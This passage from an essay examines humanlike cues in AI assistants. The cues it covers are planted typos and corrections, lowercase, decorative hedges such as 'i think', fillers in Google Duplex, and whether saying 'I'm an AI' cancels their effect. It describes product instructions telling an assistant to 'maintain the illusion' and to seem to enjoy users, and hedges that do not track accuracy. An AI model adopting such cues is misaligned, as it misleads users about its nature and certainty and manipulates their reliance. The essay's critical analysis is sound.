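Laura never corrected a typo, while the shop's assistant does. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) argue that the effect of a typo depends on whether the writer corrects it. In the earlier research they reviewed, errors left in a finished email or essay gave a bad impression. When a mistake made someone more likeable, the person had almost always corrected or at least acknowledged it.

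In two experiments, participants chatted with Angela, a simple program that followed a script. Angela wrote "helo" and corrected it to "*help", and later wrote "talking" and corrected it to "*taking". The participants had to work out for themselves whether Angela was a person. In another experiment, research assistants did the chatting and made typos as instructed. A fourth group of participants saw only a screenshot of a greeting in which the agent wrote "esle" for "else".

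The humanness score, from 1 to 7, combined answers to four questions: how human the agent seemed, how likely it was to be a human and not a bot, whether it would understand a joke, and whether it ever got tired.

| Study | What participants saw | No typo | Uncorrected typo | Corrected typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (385 people) | Chat with a program | 3.27 | not tested | 3.99 |
| 1B (200 people) | Chat with a person | 3.58 | not tested | 4.31 |
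| 1C (301 people) | Screenshot of a greeting | 2.73 | not tested | 5.15 |
| 2 (518 people) | Chat with a program | 3.45 | 3.50 | 4.07 |

In Study 2, uncorrected typos had no measurable effect on the score, while corrected typos raised it by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was much larger in Study 1C, probably because participants had only a greeting to judge the agent by, while people in the live chats could also judge it by how it responded to them.

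Corrections draw attention to typos, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. In Study 2, 66 of the 173 people who saw uncorrected typos failed to identify them, compared with 23 of the 156 who saw corrected ones. The results were the same when the researchers left out everyone who had failed this check.

Unlike most humanness scores, this one partly measures whether participants believed the agent was a person, because one of its four questions is directly about this. The agents in Study 1B were human research assistants, but those who made no typos still scored below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants were not at all sure they were talking to a human. Planted typos made participants in both studies more inclined to believe the agent was a person, which was true in Study 1B but false in Study 1A.

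Most people don't expect typos to have this effect. In a pilot survey, 403 people predicted that customers would be less interested in dealing with an agent who made and corrected typos than with one who made none. Customers who think typos only put people off are unlikely to watch for their influence.

### What a correction suggests

Bluvstein and colleagues attribute the effect to the self-awareness that a correction suggests. Someone who sends "*help" seems to be following the conversation closely and to care how the message comes across. People tend to think that machines lack this self-awareness, so the correction seems to come from a person. The humanness scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

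They also suggest that hitting a neighbouring key, as in "helo", may make an agent seem especially human because it implies a body. One of their supplementary experiments, with 391 participants, makes this less likely. It used "meat" for "meet" and "plajiarisim" for "plagiarism", which look more like spelling mistakes than slips of the finger. The agent still seemed more human when it corrected these errors, but not when it left them uncorrected. Unlike the others, this experiment was not registered in advance, but the result fits their theory.

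If they are right, the correction "*check" matters more than the typo "chekc" in the shop's chat. The typo suggests that someone is typing by hand, which has little to do with the order. The correction suggests that the assistant notices its mistakes. A customer might infer that it would also notice a wrong date, but a script that produces both the typo and the correction hasn't checked anything.

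Some evidence suggests that corrections affect what people expect from an agent. In Study 1C, participants rated an agent's likely helpfulness at 5.12 when it corrected a typo and 4.02 when it made none, though the live chat in Study 1A showed no reliable difference. Bluvstein and colleagues also report that corrected typos fairly consistently made people more willing to take an agent's recommendation. A planted correction is a bad reason to take a recommendation, because it is unrelated to the quality of the advice.

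Part of this effect may depend on users believing they are talking to a person, but in a further experiment a corrected typo also made a declared chatbot seem somewhat more human.

An AI can also correct itself honestly. Suppose the assistant tells a customer the wrong day, then checks the order again, notices the mistake and writes "sorry, thursday not friday". The customer would be right to conclude that the assistant rechecked its answer.

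Whether the typos were corrected explains much of the conflict between these experiments, but not why uncorrected typos lowered perceived humanness in two of them and left it unchanged in Study 2. Bührke and colleagues' questionnaire included competence, and their participants knew they were using a chatbot. Either might explain the difference. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a disclosed chatbot make both corrected and uncorrected typos and ask participants what they think caused them.

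Some of the researchers who created Laura have since run two experiments on minor chatbot errors more generally, reported in *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026). When an agent seemed more human, its errors seemed more normal, so users were less inclined to look for a cause and stayed more satisfied. The researchers conclude that humanlike design is important for agents that run on language models, because such agents are more likely to make errors.

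This is good for the company but could be bad for the customer. People who shrug an error off as human won't discover that the assistant is unreliable, as they might if they asked why it got something wrong.

### Simulated rewriting

Some programs correct themselves while the user watches. Zhou and Hu built a chat program in which a flashing cursor types a reply, stops, goes back and changes it. The language model, GPT-3.5, writes the whole reply before the typing begins. The software prepares a starting text, a series of edits and a final text, then plays them on the screen.

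Four settings control the timing:

- the time it takes to type each character;
- the pause before each word, where a longer pause suggests more thought;
- the time it takes to delete each character, where slower deletion suggests more careful editing;
- the speed at which the cursor moves back to a mistake.

The actual times follow a normal distribution around these settings. Other settings determine how much of the text the program deletes, inserts or modifies, from whole sentences down to single characters. A change to a character looks like someone fixing a typo. To change a word, the program replaces it with a synonym. It chooses where to edit at random and edits each item only once. It can leave the start of a sentence alone, because people rarely change it.

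Zhou and Hu write that repeated changes of wording express uncertainty, but the program chooses its edits at random, regardless of how certain the answer is. If it typed "it definitely ships friday" and then deleted "definitely", the assistant would seem less sure to the customer, although nothing about the order had changed. This could affect what the customer decides to do about the parcel, which a typo like "chekc" couldn't.

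The researchers compared three agents: one that simulated hesitation, one that simulated both hesitation and editing, and one that simulated neither. They recruited 20 people but could use the data from only 11, who each discussed hobbies with all three agents. They didn't tell participants whether a "partner" was human, and they added a wait of 5 to 15 seconds before each chat to make a human partner more believable.

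The editing agent averaged 2.9 for human-likeness on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 for the agent without simulated behaviour and 1.7 for the agent that only hesitated. Six of the 11 participants liked the editing agent best. Zhou and Hu present this as support for self-editing, but the differences were not statistically significant, and with so few participants they could easily be due to chance. The researchers also hid what the agents were, so the results are weak evidence about agents that disclose they are AI.

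The participants' comments are more useful than the scores. One participant found the corrections somewhat "creepy" because the agent seemed to be trying to mimic a human. Another thought they looked odd and advised hiding the "intermediate output of the autoregressive model", meaning the unfinished text a language model produces on the way to an answer. That person seems to have recognized the agent as an AI but mistaken the staged edits for the way it actually produces text. A model like GPT-3.5 adds text piece by piece and doesn't go back to delete it. This is only one comment, but it is an example of a false belief that "I'm an AI" would not have corrected.

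### Lowercase in current products

The evidence on lowercase is much thinner, because none of these experiments tested it separately. In the examples that Bührke and colleagues print, the chatbots with typos also write city names without capitals, so any effect of lowercase can't be separated from the effect of the misspellings.

*HumT DumT* (2025) measures how humanlike a text is by whether a language model gives it a higher probability after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". It found that users can dislike more humanlike answers. But the score reflects overall tone, so it can't show whether customers would dislike lowercase or what lowercase would lead them to believe.

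AI agents have moved into the apps where people text their friends. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting Pro subscribers text its Dot agent through iMessage and RCS, the messaging system on Android phones (Priyadarshini, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*).

Poke, an assistant from a Californian startup called the Interaction Company, emphasizes its casual style more. Its website promises "a personality who keeps things as real as a friend". Poke is also a disclosed AI, since Apple required the company to identify it clearly as AI before it could use Apple's business messaging service, according to iGeeksBlog.

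*poke* (2025), which a third party posted online, appears to contain Poke's instructions from September 2025. They tell the assistant to use lowercase if the user does, to keep its messages about as long as the user's, and to answer "hi" with something like "what's up". The software splits ordinary replies into several messages. The style rules also cover jokes and emojis, but don't call for typos.

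Copying the user's lowercase does not seem deceptive. Many people would reply in lowercase to a customer who types "when does it ship". Other lines in the instructions could mislead users more, and standard capitalization would not correct the impressions they create. Under these instructions, the assistant should "appear to genuinely enjoy talking to the user", which suggests a mind that cares. It should also "maintain the illusion" that it is a single entity, although separate agents carry out the tasks behind the scenes.

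### People who misspell on purpose

People now make deliberate typos in their own writing too. *How to make emails sound human* (Veltman, 2025) quotes Peter Sleiman, the creative director of a video agency: "I sometimes do little typos on purpose if I want to seem human." Another entrepreneur, Luca Oake, dislikes typos and writes every "I" in lowercase instead. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) reports that AI detectors are making writers rethink their vocabulary and punctuation, because readers may mistake polished human prose for a machine's.

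As a result, people may be starting to read typos differently. Nicole Ellison, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Michigan, found in earlier research on online dating that people took typos as a sign of poor education or indifference. In Hindi's *Does a typo prove you're human?* (2026), Ellison says a typo may now signal that you care, "because you took the time to write it yourself".

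The magazine editor Andy Hollandbeck (2026) rejects this reasoning in *Contrariwise*. He argues that a typo doesn't prove a person wrote the text, because anyone can tell an AI to misspell one word in every 2,000, and models trained on imperfect human writing make such mistakes anyway. Fraudsters have long added small errors to scam emails to make the messages look authentic.

Futurism's *Best Regrads* describes Sinceerly, a tool that adds mistakes to polished emails. Its "Subtle" mode typically puts a typo in the first sentence. Its "CEO" mode makes the message very short and entirely lowercase, and sometimes adds "sent from my iPhone", according to ISPR's *Sinceerly uses AI to make your AI-generated emails seem more human* (2026).

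In that mode, lowercase works much like a planted typo. Together with the line about the phone, it suggests that a busy executive typed the message with their thumbs, which is false if the sender used an AI at a desk. So lowercase can mislead when a sender uses it to fake how they wrote a message. The shop's assistant uses it only to set a tone, and the customer already knows it's an AI.

The new meaning Ellison describes could make a planted typo more misleading. If customers come to see typos as a sign that somebody took trouble over a message, "chekc" will suggest care as well as typing. A person who leaves a typo in an email may have spent ten minutes writing it, but "chekc" took the shop's assistant no more trouble than "check" would have.

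## Hedges and filler words

The "i think" in "hmm i think it ships friday" can be accurate even when a program writes it, unlike a planted typo. If the courier misses one collection in five, "i think" correctly tells the reader that Friday is not certain.

### What "I think" changes

The philosopher Peter van Elswyk argues in *Hedged testimony* that a plain statement signals that the speaker knows it to be true, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. Whether "i think" works as a hedge depends on the question. "i think friday" is a hedged answer to "when does it ship?", but not to "when do you think it'll ship?", because there the customer asked what the speaker thinks.

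A hedge also reduces what the speaker has to answer for. "How do you know?" is a reasonable response to "it ships friday" but an odd one to "it probably ships friday". So people who know the answer may hedge to avoid blame if something goes wrong, which Van Elswyk calls strategic hedging. They say nothing untrue, since someone who knows the date also believes it. But they imply that they don't know, and they give the listener less reason to believe the date than they could have.

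Van Elswyk points out that strategic hedging is very hard to catch, because the speaker can always claim to have been unsure. It should be easier to catch in an AI, because anyone with the transcripts can collect thousands of its hedged answers and count how many were wrong.

### Calibrated and decorative hedges

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a hedge is calibrated if answers containing it are right about as often as its wording leads readers to expect. A hedge is decorative if an agent adds it for tone, regardless of how likely the answer is to be wrong.

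Suppose two agents each write "i think" on 100 answers, and the first is right on 98 of them and the second on 60. A customer who double-checks every hedged answer will find two mistakes from the first agent and 40 from the second, so the first agent's hedges mostly waste the customer's time.

These figures don't settle whether the hedge tracks anything, because that also depends on how often the agent is right when it *doesn't* hedge. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, measure the connection with a statistic called Yule's Y. They compare weakening phrases with strengthening ones such as "I am sure". With plain answers in place of the strengthened ones, the formula is:

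Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) ÷ (√(ad) + √(bc))

Here *a* is the number of hedged answers that are wrong, *b* hedged and right, *c* plain and wrong, and *d* plain and right. Y is 0 if hedging has no connection with error, positive if hedged answers are wrong more often, and negative if they are wrong less often. Suppose each agent also gives 100 plain answers, and add a third agent for comparison:

| Agent | Hedged answers right | Plain answers right | Yule's Y |
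|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0 |
| Second | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.56 |
| Third | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0 |

The first agent's hedges give customers no useful information. The second agent hedges its risky answers and not its safe ones. The third agent also scores 0, but a customer is right to heed its hedges, since four in ten of the hedged answers are wrong. The problem is that it gives no warning with its other answers, which are just as unreliable.

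The phrase "i think" doesn't correspond to an exact percentage. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A company therefore has plenty of room to argue about borderline cases, but little room to argue about the first agent, whose hedged answers are wrong one time in 50, no more often than its plain ones.

### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

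Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial language models the same 250 trivia questions and changed only the social setting in the prompt. In different versions, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen addressing a monarch.

In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were no harder, so the extra uncertainty came from the role. The match between the models' phrasing and their accuracy also varied widely between settings, from perfect to reversed, with hedges on right answers and confident phrases on wrong ones. The six models included small ones, such as GPT-4o mini, that are now well behind the best. Still, the experiment shows how a company that gives its assistant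 a deferential character could get decorative hedges without asking for them.

Chatbots often express too little doubt. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, but it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Training may be partly responsible. Ulmer and colleagues also review research in which the reward models that score answers during training gave hedged statements negative scores and plain statements higher ones.

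A hedge can also be faithful without being accurate. A sincere person who says "I'm fairly sure" and turns out to be wrong has reported their confidence correctly. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether language models at least meet this lower standard. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times:

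confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers ÷ repeat answers)

If a model writes "i think it ships friday" and seven of ten repeat answers also give Friday, its confidence in Friday is 0.7. Averaging this figure over every sentence in which the model uses "i think" gives the confidence that the phrase expresses for that model. Even if a model used "perhaps" in an unusual way, readers could learn to interpret it if the usage were consistent.

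Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions and found that the confidence behind a given phrase was not very consistent. Within one kind of task, a phrase's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. The error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29 when they applied the same average to a different kind of task. Different phrases also reflected similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly stable order, but for several of them much of that stability came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Leaving out unhedged sentences lowered the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings from 0.88 to 0.27.

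So a reader may learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from whether it chose "probably" or "i think". A shop assistant's hedges may be less informative than those in Liu and Cohan's study, where the models were told to hedge when uncertain. An assistant told to sound relaxed has another reason to write "i think".

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models' use of "I think" and "probably" doesn't reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when users sounded anxious, which suggests the models were responding to tone instead of evidence.

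*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) presents a method developers can use to match a model's hedges to its uncertainty. The method samples the model's answers to a question, adds hedges that reflect how much the answers agree, and trains the model on the result. It aims to change how the model words its answers without changing its underlying beliefs. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, it will still sound confident.

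### What readers do with a hedge

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

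*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". Differences this large make decorative hedges a practical problem, because an agent that uses the same hedge on right and wrong answers will turn people away from both.

Later research suggests that expressing more doubt does not always make users more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that attached information about uncertainty to single words, to the relations an answer asserts, or to the answer as a whole. Attaching it to single words made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at spotting its errors. Attaching it to relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the AI's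 stated doubts as a substitute for checking.

A customer might treat "i think" in the same way. An assistant that hedges on some dates seems to have separated the doubtful ones from the firm ones, so its unhedged dates look more reliable. But if the hedges were added only to sound human, they don't indicate which dates are doubtful.

### Hedging as politeness

A designer might reply that "i think" is just politeness and that nobody reads it as a report of doubt. People do hedge to be polite. "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" is kinder than "You misunderstood this paragraph", and Ulmer and colleagues note that people hedge more when they talk to a boss, a teacher or a parent.

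Listeners also allow for tact. In one study that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. They may have assumed the speaker was softening bad news.

But the listeners in that study had a reason to suspect tact. A customer who reads "i think the return window may have closed" can likewise guess that the assistant is softening bad news. A Friday shipping date doesn't contradict or refuse the customer, so there is little to soften, and doubt is the more natural reading of a hedge. The results on reliance also count against the designer's reply, because "I'm not sure, maybe it's" would not have cut reliance to 4% if nobody read hedges as doubt.

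The reply applies better to regular customers. One who has had 50 hedged dates from the same assistant, all correct, will probably stop noticing the hedge. The company can then no longer use the same words to warn that customer about a date that really is doubtful.

A shop can sound friendly without hedging. The message "good news, it ships friday" is as casual as "i think it ships friday" but doesn't make the date sound uncertain.

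### "Uh" and "um"

In *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking* (2002), the psychologists Clark and Fox Tree argue that fillers are ordinary English words with meanings. In their account, speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer one. They treat anything else a listener infers, such as that the speaker is searching for a name or is in doubt, as an implicature rather than part of the word's meaning.

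Their main evidence is a 170,000-word collection of recorded British conversations, in which a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" only 29%. They also cite an experiment in which students answered trivia questions, such as which sport awards the Stanley Cup. The students took an average of 8.83 seconds to reach an answer after saying "um", 2.65 seconds after "uh" and 2.23 seconds with no filler. The students seem to have sensed how long the search would take before they finished it.

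The psycholinguist Willem Levelt put forward the rival view that fillers are symptoms. In his view, trouble planning a sentence makes a speaker say "uh", much as dust makes a person sneeze, and the sound doesn't mean anything. Clark and Fox Tree object that people can control their fillers, as trained public speakers do, and that other languages have different ones, such as "este" in Spanish. We can't settle the question from the figures on delays, because worse trouble could trigger "um" where milder trouble triggers "uh".

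If "um" is a word that announces a delay, a voice agent that says it while searching a database is accurate in one respect, since a delay is coming. If software inserts "um" into speech that is ready to play, the only delay is the one the "um" creates. On Levelt's view, "um" is a symptom of trouble in planning a sentence, so a scripted "um" is fake in both cases, like the planted typo.

The "hmm" in the shop's chat is hard to justify on either view, because it arrives in the same message as the answer, too late to signal a delay.

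Listeners take a filler as a sign of doubt as well as delay. Clark and Fox Tree cite a study in which people judged speakers less sure of their answers after an "uh" or "um" than after a silent pause of the same length. A voice agent that says "um, Friday" can therefore cast doubt on the date without using a hedge. Even when the "um" fills a real delay, it may mislead listeners about how certain the answer is.

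### Google Duplex

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones restaurants and hair salons to make bookings. In Scientific American's transcript of the salon call, Duplex asked for a haircut for a client, then said, "Um, I'm looking for something on May 3". When the receptionist asked for a second to look, it answered "Mm-hmm". The receptionist apparently did not know that the caller was a machine.

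Fortune (2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who accused Google of adding filler sounds "to deceive the human on the other end" and noted that the audience cheered. Google promised to build in disclosure but did not explain how it would work, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

Two of the project's leaders, Leviathan and Matias (2018), had described the fillers in *Google Duplex* on the day of the launch. The system added "hmm" and "uh" when it joined very different pieces of recorded sound or inserted "synthetic waits", to signal that it was still processing. By Clark and Fox Tree's account, a filler was accurate when the system really was still processing, but one that smoothed over a join between two sounds didn't signal anything.

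Some of Duplex's hesitation worked much like a calibrated hedge, because it tracked a risk of error. When the person who answered the phone said something simple like "hello?" and expected an instant response, Duplex switched to faster, less reliable processing. In extreme cases, it replied without waiting for its main neural network, and it usually made those replies more hesitant, as a person might if they hadn't quite understood.

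By June 2018, Duplex was introducing itself as Google's automated booking service, but it still said "um". *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes a demonstration call in which Duplex said "Um, can I book a table" directly after the disclosure. Google defended the fillers by saying they made the system better at getting bookings. Scott Huffman, a vice president of engineering, said "We're not trying to trick people" and played a recording of an early, stilted prototype. People had hung up on that prototype, and the success rate rose with each step towards a more natural voice.

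That history doesn't show what the fillers contributed, because the voice was improving in other ways at the same time. It also doesn't show why they helped. They may have made people more comfortable, or made them think a person was calling. Comparing disclosed calls with and without "um" could separate the two explanations. For a table booking, though, any remaining false impression is slight. The restaurant has to decide whether it has a free table on Saturday, and the caller's apparent hesitation doesn't affect that.

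### Fillers that cover a wait

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested fillers with 54 people in virtual reality. Each participant talked to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist, whose lines came from a language model. The characters took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. During the wait, some stood silently, some had a loading icon and a processing sound, and some struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

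At 4 and 6.5 seconds, the thinking pose and spoken filler made the characters seem quicker to respond, but did not reliably make them seem more competent or engaging, or leave a better impression. The loading icon had no reliable effect on any rating. Asked afterwards which version they would want in future applications, 35 of the 54 participants chose the humanlike fillers.

The system needed only about 1.5 of the 6.5 seconds to produce a reply. The researchers added the rest, so for roughly five seconds the character gestured as if thinking when its answer was already available. One participant wrote that the gestures "made it more of a real world experience", and another that they "made me subconsciously realize they were thinking". The second comment describes a false belief about most of a long wait, even though the participant knew the characters were virtual.

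But that belief doesn't seem to have done much harm. If people had given the characters much credit for thinking, they should have rated them as more competent, and they didn't do so reliably. Longer waits without a filler lowered the competence ratings, whereas in text chat a wait of several seconds can make an answer seem more thoughtful. Silence is more awkward in speech, and a filler confirms that the other side has heard. Maslych and colleagues nevertheless suggest replacing fillers with a loading signal, or using no signal, where accuracy matters more than being liked, because people may check a humanlike agent's answers less carefully.

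### Voices that breathe and laugh

Newer voice agents imitate more than filler words like "um". In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a GPT-4o voice that laughed and changed its tone in conversation. In 2025, the startup Sesame released a demo of two voices, Maya and Miles, that take audible breaths, chuckle and sometimes stumble over a word.

A breath is the spoken counterpart of a typo. People breathe between phrases because they have lungs, so a synthetic breath falsely suggests that a voice agent has a body. But a caller who knows the agent is an AI has little reason to act on that suggestion. A laugh suggests amusement, and therefore a mind. That matters more to someone who talks to a companion app every night than to someone booking a table.

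Hesitation remains the cue most likely to affect a decision. In a system like Duplex, software inserted fillers at particular points, for reasons its engineers could explain. A model that learns from recorded speech may reproduce "um" because people say it, without following an explicit rule. Such models can also answer with almost no delay, as Maslych and colleagues note of GPT-4o, so there is less of a pause for an "um" to fill.

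Researchers could test such a model the way the trivia experiment tested students, by asking it questions of varying difficulty and comparing the answers that follow an "um" with those that don't. If the answers after "um" took longer to arrive or were wrong more often, callers would be right to pay attention to it.

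## What the statement "I am an AI" corrects

The first line of the shop's chat, "I'm an AI," only tells the customer what is writing. The shop can answer most complaints about its assistant by pointing to that line and arguing that it corrected any false impression before the dots, the typo and the "i think" appeared. Speakers do withdraw implied messages by adding a few words, but those words have to address what the speaker implied.

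### How a speaker takes back an implicature

Suppose the passer-by who mentions a garage round the corner adds "but I don't know if it's open". The driver stops counting on petrol. The addition doesn't contradict the first remark, because the passer-by never said the garage was open. Adding "but there isn't a garage" would contradict it.

*Conversational implicature and the cancellability test* (Blome-Tillmann, 2008) quotes a test that Grice based on this difference. A speaker who has implied p can explicitly cancel the implicature by adding "but not p" or "I do not mean to imply that p". The situation can also cancel it. If two people are listing the buildings on a street for a map, "there is a garage round the corner" implies nothing about petrol. According to Grice, both kinds of cancellation are possible because implicatures depend on cooperation, and a speaker can opt out of cooperating.

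The assistant could cancel its hedge by writing "i think it ships friday, but i say 'i think' in every message and the date is firm". Saying "I'm an AI" doesn't cancel the hedge, because an AI can have good reason to doubt a date, such as an unreliable courier or an incomplete order record.

The disclosure would cancel the hedge if everybody knew that chatbots write "i think" only for tone. A defender of the shop could make this reply, but people don't seem to treat AI messages that way yet. In the game with coloured shapes, participants still drew inferences from messages they attributed to ChatGPT, though weaker ones than they drew from an adult's.

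The philosopher Matthew Weiner argued in 2006 that explicitly denying an implicature doesn't always cancel it. In his example, Alice is sprawled across two seats on a crowded train, and Sarah, who is standing, says she is curious whether it would be physically possible for Alice to make room. Sarah then adds that she is "just curious" and isn't suggesting Alice should. This has the form of a cancellation, but it makes the request ruder.

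Blome-Tillmann accepts the example but defends a weaker test with a science-fiction version of it. Sarah is now an engineer testing a beam meant to pin Alice to her seat. When she asks the same question, Alice is baffled, and Sarah apologises and says she didn't mean that Alice should move. This does cancel the implicature, so Blome-Tillmann requires only that a speaker could cancel it in *some* situation. *Conversational Implicatures Are Still Cancellable* defends Grice more directly, arguing that Weiner's speaker fails to cancel the implicature because she doesn't intend to.

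The dispute shows that a disclaimer has to be believable as well as correctly worded. If the assistant wrote "friday might be tight, not that i'm telling you to buy express", many customers would read the second half as a sales pitch.

### Why a typo can't be cancelled

A customer who takes "chekc" for a typing slip isn't relying on anyone's cooperation, so the assistant can't cancel the inference by adding "but I don't mean to imply that I'm typing." Similarly, a doctor who suspects measles from a patient's spots wouldn't change their mind because the patient said the spots weren't meant to suggest it, but would on learning that the spots were paint.

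A natural sign stops being evidence when the observer learns that something else caused it. Discrediting a sign this way differs from cancellation because it requires information about what caused the sign, regardless of what the speaker meant.

The statement "I'm an AI" gives customers part of that information about the typo. Anyone who thinks about it will realise that a program can't hit the wrong key, but few people think about a misspelled word. The statement gives them no reason to doubt the eight-second wait, because they would expect an AI to be searching records during that time.

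### A corrected typo from a known chatbot

In Study 3, Bluvstein and colleagues tested whether a typo still works after disclosure. The 386 participants watched an agent called Angela greet a phone company's customer, with the messages appearing one at a time. They didn't chat with Angela themselves.

The researchers told one group that the company was training a new AI-powered chatbot and another that it was training a new employee. They told the remaining participants only that the company was developing a chat platform. To half of each group, Angela wrote "esle" for "else" and corrected it in the next message.

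The humanness score used three of the four questions from the earlier studies: how human Angela seemed, whether she would get a joke, and whether she ever got tired. The researchers left out the fourth, whether she was a bot or a human, because they had already told two of the groups the answer.

| What participants knew about Angela | No typo | Corrected typo | Gain | Gain in standard deviations (d) |
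|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Not stated | 3.14 | 4.97 | 1.83 | 1.34 |
| She is a human | 3.78 | 5.30 | 1.52 | 1.10 |

All 127 people in the chatbot group correctly reported afterwards that Angela was a chatbot. The typo still raised her score, but disclosure cut the increase to about two-fifths of what it was when her identity was unclear. Even with the typo, her score in this group stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

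Participants also rated Angela's expected helpfulness, meaning how likely she was to solve their problem and to understand them. Across all three groups, the corrected typo raised this rating from 4.10 to 4.59. Participants expected less of a chatbot (3.61) than of an employee (4.85), but the researchers found no sign that the typo's benefit depended on whether participants thought Angela was a chatbot or an employee. Roughly 64 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in that benefit.

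### Seeming human and being helpful

The employee group's ratings show that the humanness score is a poor measure of whether people think they are talking to a person. When Angela made no typo, participants who had been told she was a new employee gave her only 3.78, though most of them knew she was a person. They were presumably rating how impersonal her greeting was, and the participants who gave the chatbot 3.25 may have been doing the same.

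Answers to one of the three questions could reveal a false belief, because a program doesn't get tired. But Bluvstein and colleagues report that their results also hold when the question about how human the agent seemed is taken alone. That question is about appearances, and "quite human, for a chatbot" is a sensible answer.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) shows that a chatbot can seem more human without people crediting it with a better mind. In an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries, participants rated the most humanlike of four chatbot versions as more "humanlike" than the least humanlike one, but not reliably higher on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

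The shop has a harder time explaining away the higher rating for expected helpfulness. Whether an agent can solve your problem is a matter of fact, and customers act on what they believe about it. The higher rating might turn out to be correct, so it doesn't prove that customers believed something false. But a scripted typo is a bad reason to rate an agent higher, and the disclosure didn't measurably help.

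### Alief and habit

The philosopher Tamar Gendler offers one explanation for why people who know that Angela is a chatbot still respond to her typo. Visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe it will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some still cling to the side. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) calls the state behind the clinging an alief, a bundle of associations set off by something in a person's surroundings or thoughts. The bundle typically consists of an impression, a feeling and a readiness to act. On the Skywalk, its content is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

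Aliefs can persist while a person is thinking about the truth. Gendler describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin in which people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles. The participants then labelled the bottles themselves, one "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle. The word "cyanide" put them off even though they knew the bottle held sugar and had labelled it "not poison".

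On this account, a corrected typo might trigger a reaction like "somebody careful, paying attention, fine to trust", whatever the customer believes about who is writing. If so, adding the word "AI" won't prevent that reaction, just as adding "not" didn't cancel the effect of the word "cyanide".

The other explanation is the mindless social habit that Nass and Moon described. Someone used to forgiving colleagues' typos might forgive Angela's without thinking about what she is, though Heyselaar's failed replication suggests that such habits aren't fully automatic.

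The two accounts lead to different predictions about reminders. A habit that depends on people not thinking about the machine should weaken when they are reminded of it, while an alief should persist. Study 3 can't show which account is right, because its participants remembered what Angela was when asked but may not have had it in mind as they rated her. A better test would display "Angela is a chatbot" next to the typo while participants rate her.

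Either account supports Damiano and Dumouchel's objection that an automatic response needn't involve deception. A customer who merely feels warmer towards the assistant has made no mistake, just as a visitor who trembles on the Skywalk hasn't misjudged the strength of the glass. Gendler agrees that an alief doesn't involve accepting anything as true.

People who form strong attachments to AI companions seem to separate what they feel from what they believe. *Digital Companionship* (2025) reports that users feel the full emotional weight of a humanlike relationship but stop short of recognising the companion as a conscious being. About a third of the users in the study also reported bad effects, including shame about the relationship. So a feeling can do harm without resting on a false belief, but it is then wrong to call the problem deception.

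The objection holds for warmth, but not for the people who waited for GPT-4o and wrote that the AI had been thinking, because they were stating a belief about what had happened. Gendler also writes that something is amiss when people's aliefs conflict with their beliefs, because they may act against what they know. A company that uses a typo to get a customer to rely on an answer more than the customer's beliefs justify could be manipulating the customer, even if it deceives nobody.

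### What customers do after a disclosure

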